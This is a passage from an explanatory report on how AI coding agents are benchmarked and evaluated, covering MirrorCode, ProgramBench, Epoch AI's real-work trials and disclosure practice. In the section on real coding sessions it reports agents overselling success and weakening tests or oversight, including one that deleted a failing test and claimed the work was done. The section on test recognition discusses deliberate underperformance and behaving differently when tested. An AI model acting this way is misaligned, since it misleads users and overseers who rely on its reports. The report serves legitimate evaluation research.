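|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages the agent must use | Up to six | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Token budget per run | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

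One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's limit would have stopped it after a week. The leaderboard uses three runs per task, which is enough for a reasonable average, but an agent that fails all three runs could still have a success rate of up to 63% on that task.

The sandbox that Epoch AI uses for grading doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't pass by calling it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat as a test, none succeeded with the current harness. Memorization is a more serious concern, because the models have probably seen these programs' source code in training. However, they rebuilt several programs even though a screening test found no sign that they had memorized them, and failed on others where the test did find signs. Epoch AI infers that memorization isn't the main explanation for the results but can't rule out that it contributes.

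### Partial credit and perfect scores

Epoch AI's best-known example shows how much the threshold matters. Epoch reports that Opus 4.7 "solved" gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours, and estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. According to a footnote, the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates. That is a failure under the benchmark's own rule, but for most users the program would probably be as good as finished.

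Even a very good program can find it hard to get a perfect score on a long test suite. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them only 46% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, since one mistake often breaks many at once, but the calculation shows how a nearly correct program can still count as a failure.

Partial credit can overstate what an agent has solved. Before Yang and colleagues added quality checks, a trivially wrong program passed an average of 18.5% of the tests, mostly because some tests checked very little. The checks reduced that to 3.7%, and the last step removed every test that program could pass. Repeated tests can also distort a score by rewarding the same feature several times, so Vetto removes duplicates from its version of the benchmark. It also tries to keep agents from earning most of the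 score by copying only a program's surface.

Yang and colleagues treat the share of tests passed as useful only for comparing models. A program that passes 95% of 770 tests can still fail 38, and any one of them could reveal a basic flaw. A perfect score doesn't prove that two programs behave the same, either. The tests for FFmpeg run only 46.7% of its lines of code, so a rebuilt version could pass them all and still get much of the untested behavior wrong.

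### What sandbox scores leave out

A test suite usually checks what a program does, not how well it is built. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a replacement could be many times slower than the original and still pass. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Some of the difference comes from features that the agent left out, though shorter code can also be an improvement. Developers generally find a few very large files harder to maintain than many smaller ones.

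Agents also don't always follow a project's conventions. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, checks whether agents use the functions that Rails already provides. In 8 of its 63 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own replacement instead, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 14. Such a replacement can pass the tests, but the project's maintainers wouldn't want it.

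Much of a programmer's or researcher's work has no automatic test, so Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models each got 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model started with its own workspace, a Google account and about the same information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

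*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points on the grading rubric. The paper stresses that 65% is still a failed task, because someone would have to find and fix every mistake. In one case, Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the tested models' abilities, a mistake a careless evaluator might also make.

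The next round, in November, covered newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

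A 17-point gap between models with indistinguishable benchmark scores is a good reason to doubt that those scores carry over to other work. But the tasks were few and came from one organization, whose own staff judged the results. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks were kept. Before the October report, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

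### Behavior in real coding sessions

Sandbox grading does not cover the agent's final message, but people using coding agents often rely on that message to decide what to review. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behavior, looked for misleading reports in records of actual use.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analyzed about 8,600 sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work, using an AI judge to detect two kinds of behavior. "Overselling success" means making misleading claims about the work, such as calling an unfinished task done. "Monitor evasion" means weakening tests, reviews or other oversight without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product.

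| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported that the tests were converted. A sandbox grader with its own copy of the tests would have detected the missing work but not the false claim.

The large difference between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on the users, their projects and how they set up their agents. Zhang warns against comparing models, because each one handled a different, nonrandom set of sessions. The judge's design prioritized avoiding false alarms in severe cases, so it may have missed some. At a rate of nearly 2% of sessions, a developer who starts ten a day could expect about one severe case of overselling a week.

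### When a model recognizes a test

Another advantage of records of real use is that the model is doing actual work for someone, so there is less to indicate a test. Gui found that some models in sealed environments identified their setting as a sandboxed benchmark and kept looking for the answer anyway.

A model's awareness that it is being tested casts much more doubt on its failures than on its solves. A solve is still good evidence of skill, because knowing that it is being graded isn't enough for a model to write a correct program. The main exception is a model that recognizes a public task and remembers the solution. A failure is weaker evidence because the model could have failed on purpose. Repeating the run wouldn't expose this, because the model could fail on purpose every time, and any limit on its success rate calculated from zero successes would then be wrong.

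Test recognition weakens claims about conduct the most. A model that follows the rules in a test it recognizes might not follow them elsewhere. It might also cheat more in a test, where nothing real seems to be at stake, than in someone's actual project. Evaluators can't tell from test results alone whether a model behaves better or worse in tests than in real use. Real sessions help show this, but they can't replace a controlled test of skill because they have no known correct answer and users don't assign models to tasks at random.

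### What a report should disclose

CAISI recommends that evaluators share their transcripts or, if they can't, the configuration of the runs and the method they used to review them. It also asks benchmark developers to document what an agent may use and which rules its prompt should contain, so that different evaluators run the same test. Together with the practice of the benchmarks above, this gives a fairly complete list:

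| Disclosure | Published example |
|---|---|
| Model, version and reasoning setting | MirrorCode uses high reasoning effort wherever the model offers it |
| Harness and version | MirrorCode's harness is open source |
| Task set and version | Terminal-Bench has version numbers that show when old scores stop being comparable |
| Time, token and hardware limits | ProgramBench gives each run 6 hours, 1,000 steps, 20 processors and 60 GB of memory |
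| Network policy | ProgramBench blocks the internet and tells the agent so |
| Number of runs and success measure | MirrorCode averages three runs per task and counts only perfect scores |
| Excluded tasks and runs | Terminal-Bench gives reasons for each group of tasks it removed |
| Cheating rule and how cheated runs count | ProgramBench never counts a run flagged for cheating as resolved |
| Transcripts and results for each task | Stanford AIMS Lab publishes ProgramBench results by model and task |

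The name of a score can include some of this information. Epoch AI labels its leaderboard "MirrorCode (ML, +Private, 2L)", which stands for medium and large programs, private ones included, in two languages. The label is awkward, but it keeps people from confusing two sets of scores that share a name.

Results for each task are probably the most neglected item on the list. Readers who see only an average can't tell whether an agent solved half the tasks every time or all of them half the time. They also can't calculate pass@k or pass^k, compare two agents task by task, or exclude a task that later turns out to be broken.

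### Openness and leaks

Published transcripts contain successful solutions, so they can leak answers just as published tasks can. Private benchmarks avoid this, but outsiders cannot check them. Real-SWE, for example, uses code that its owners have never published, so readers have to take Specific Labs' word that the ten tasks are fair.

Evaluators can publish most of the items in the table without revealing answers to the next model. These include the limits, the network policy, the number of runs, the exclusions and even the result for each task under a code name. Publishing conflicts with keeping the answers secret mainly for the tasks, tests and transcripts.

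Epoch AI handles MirrorCode much as CAISI suggests, releasing 22 of the 25 programs and keeping three private. A model that does much better on the public programs than on the private ones may have learned the public ones. But the leaderboard includes only two of the private programs, each run three times in each of two languages. That gives 12 private runs per model, which could reveal a huge gap but not a moderate one.

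ProgramBench can be more open than most benchmarks because its tests come from running programs that anyone can run again. Yang and colleagues describe adding tests as trivial. If models start to learn the published tests, the maintainers can generate new ones for the same programs, although new tests wouldn't help against a model that has memorized the programs' source code.
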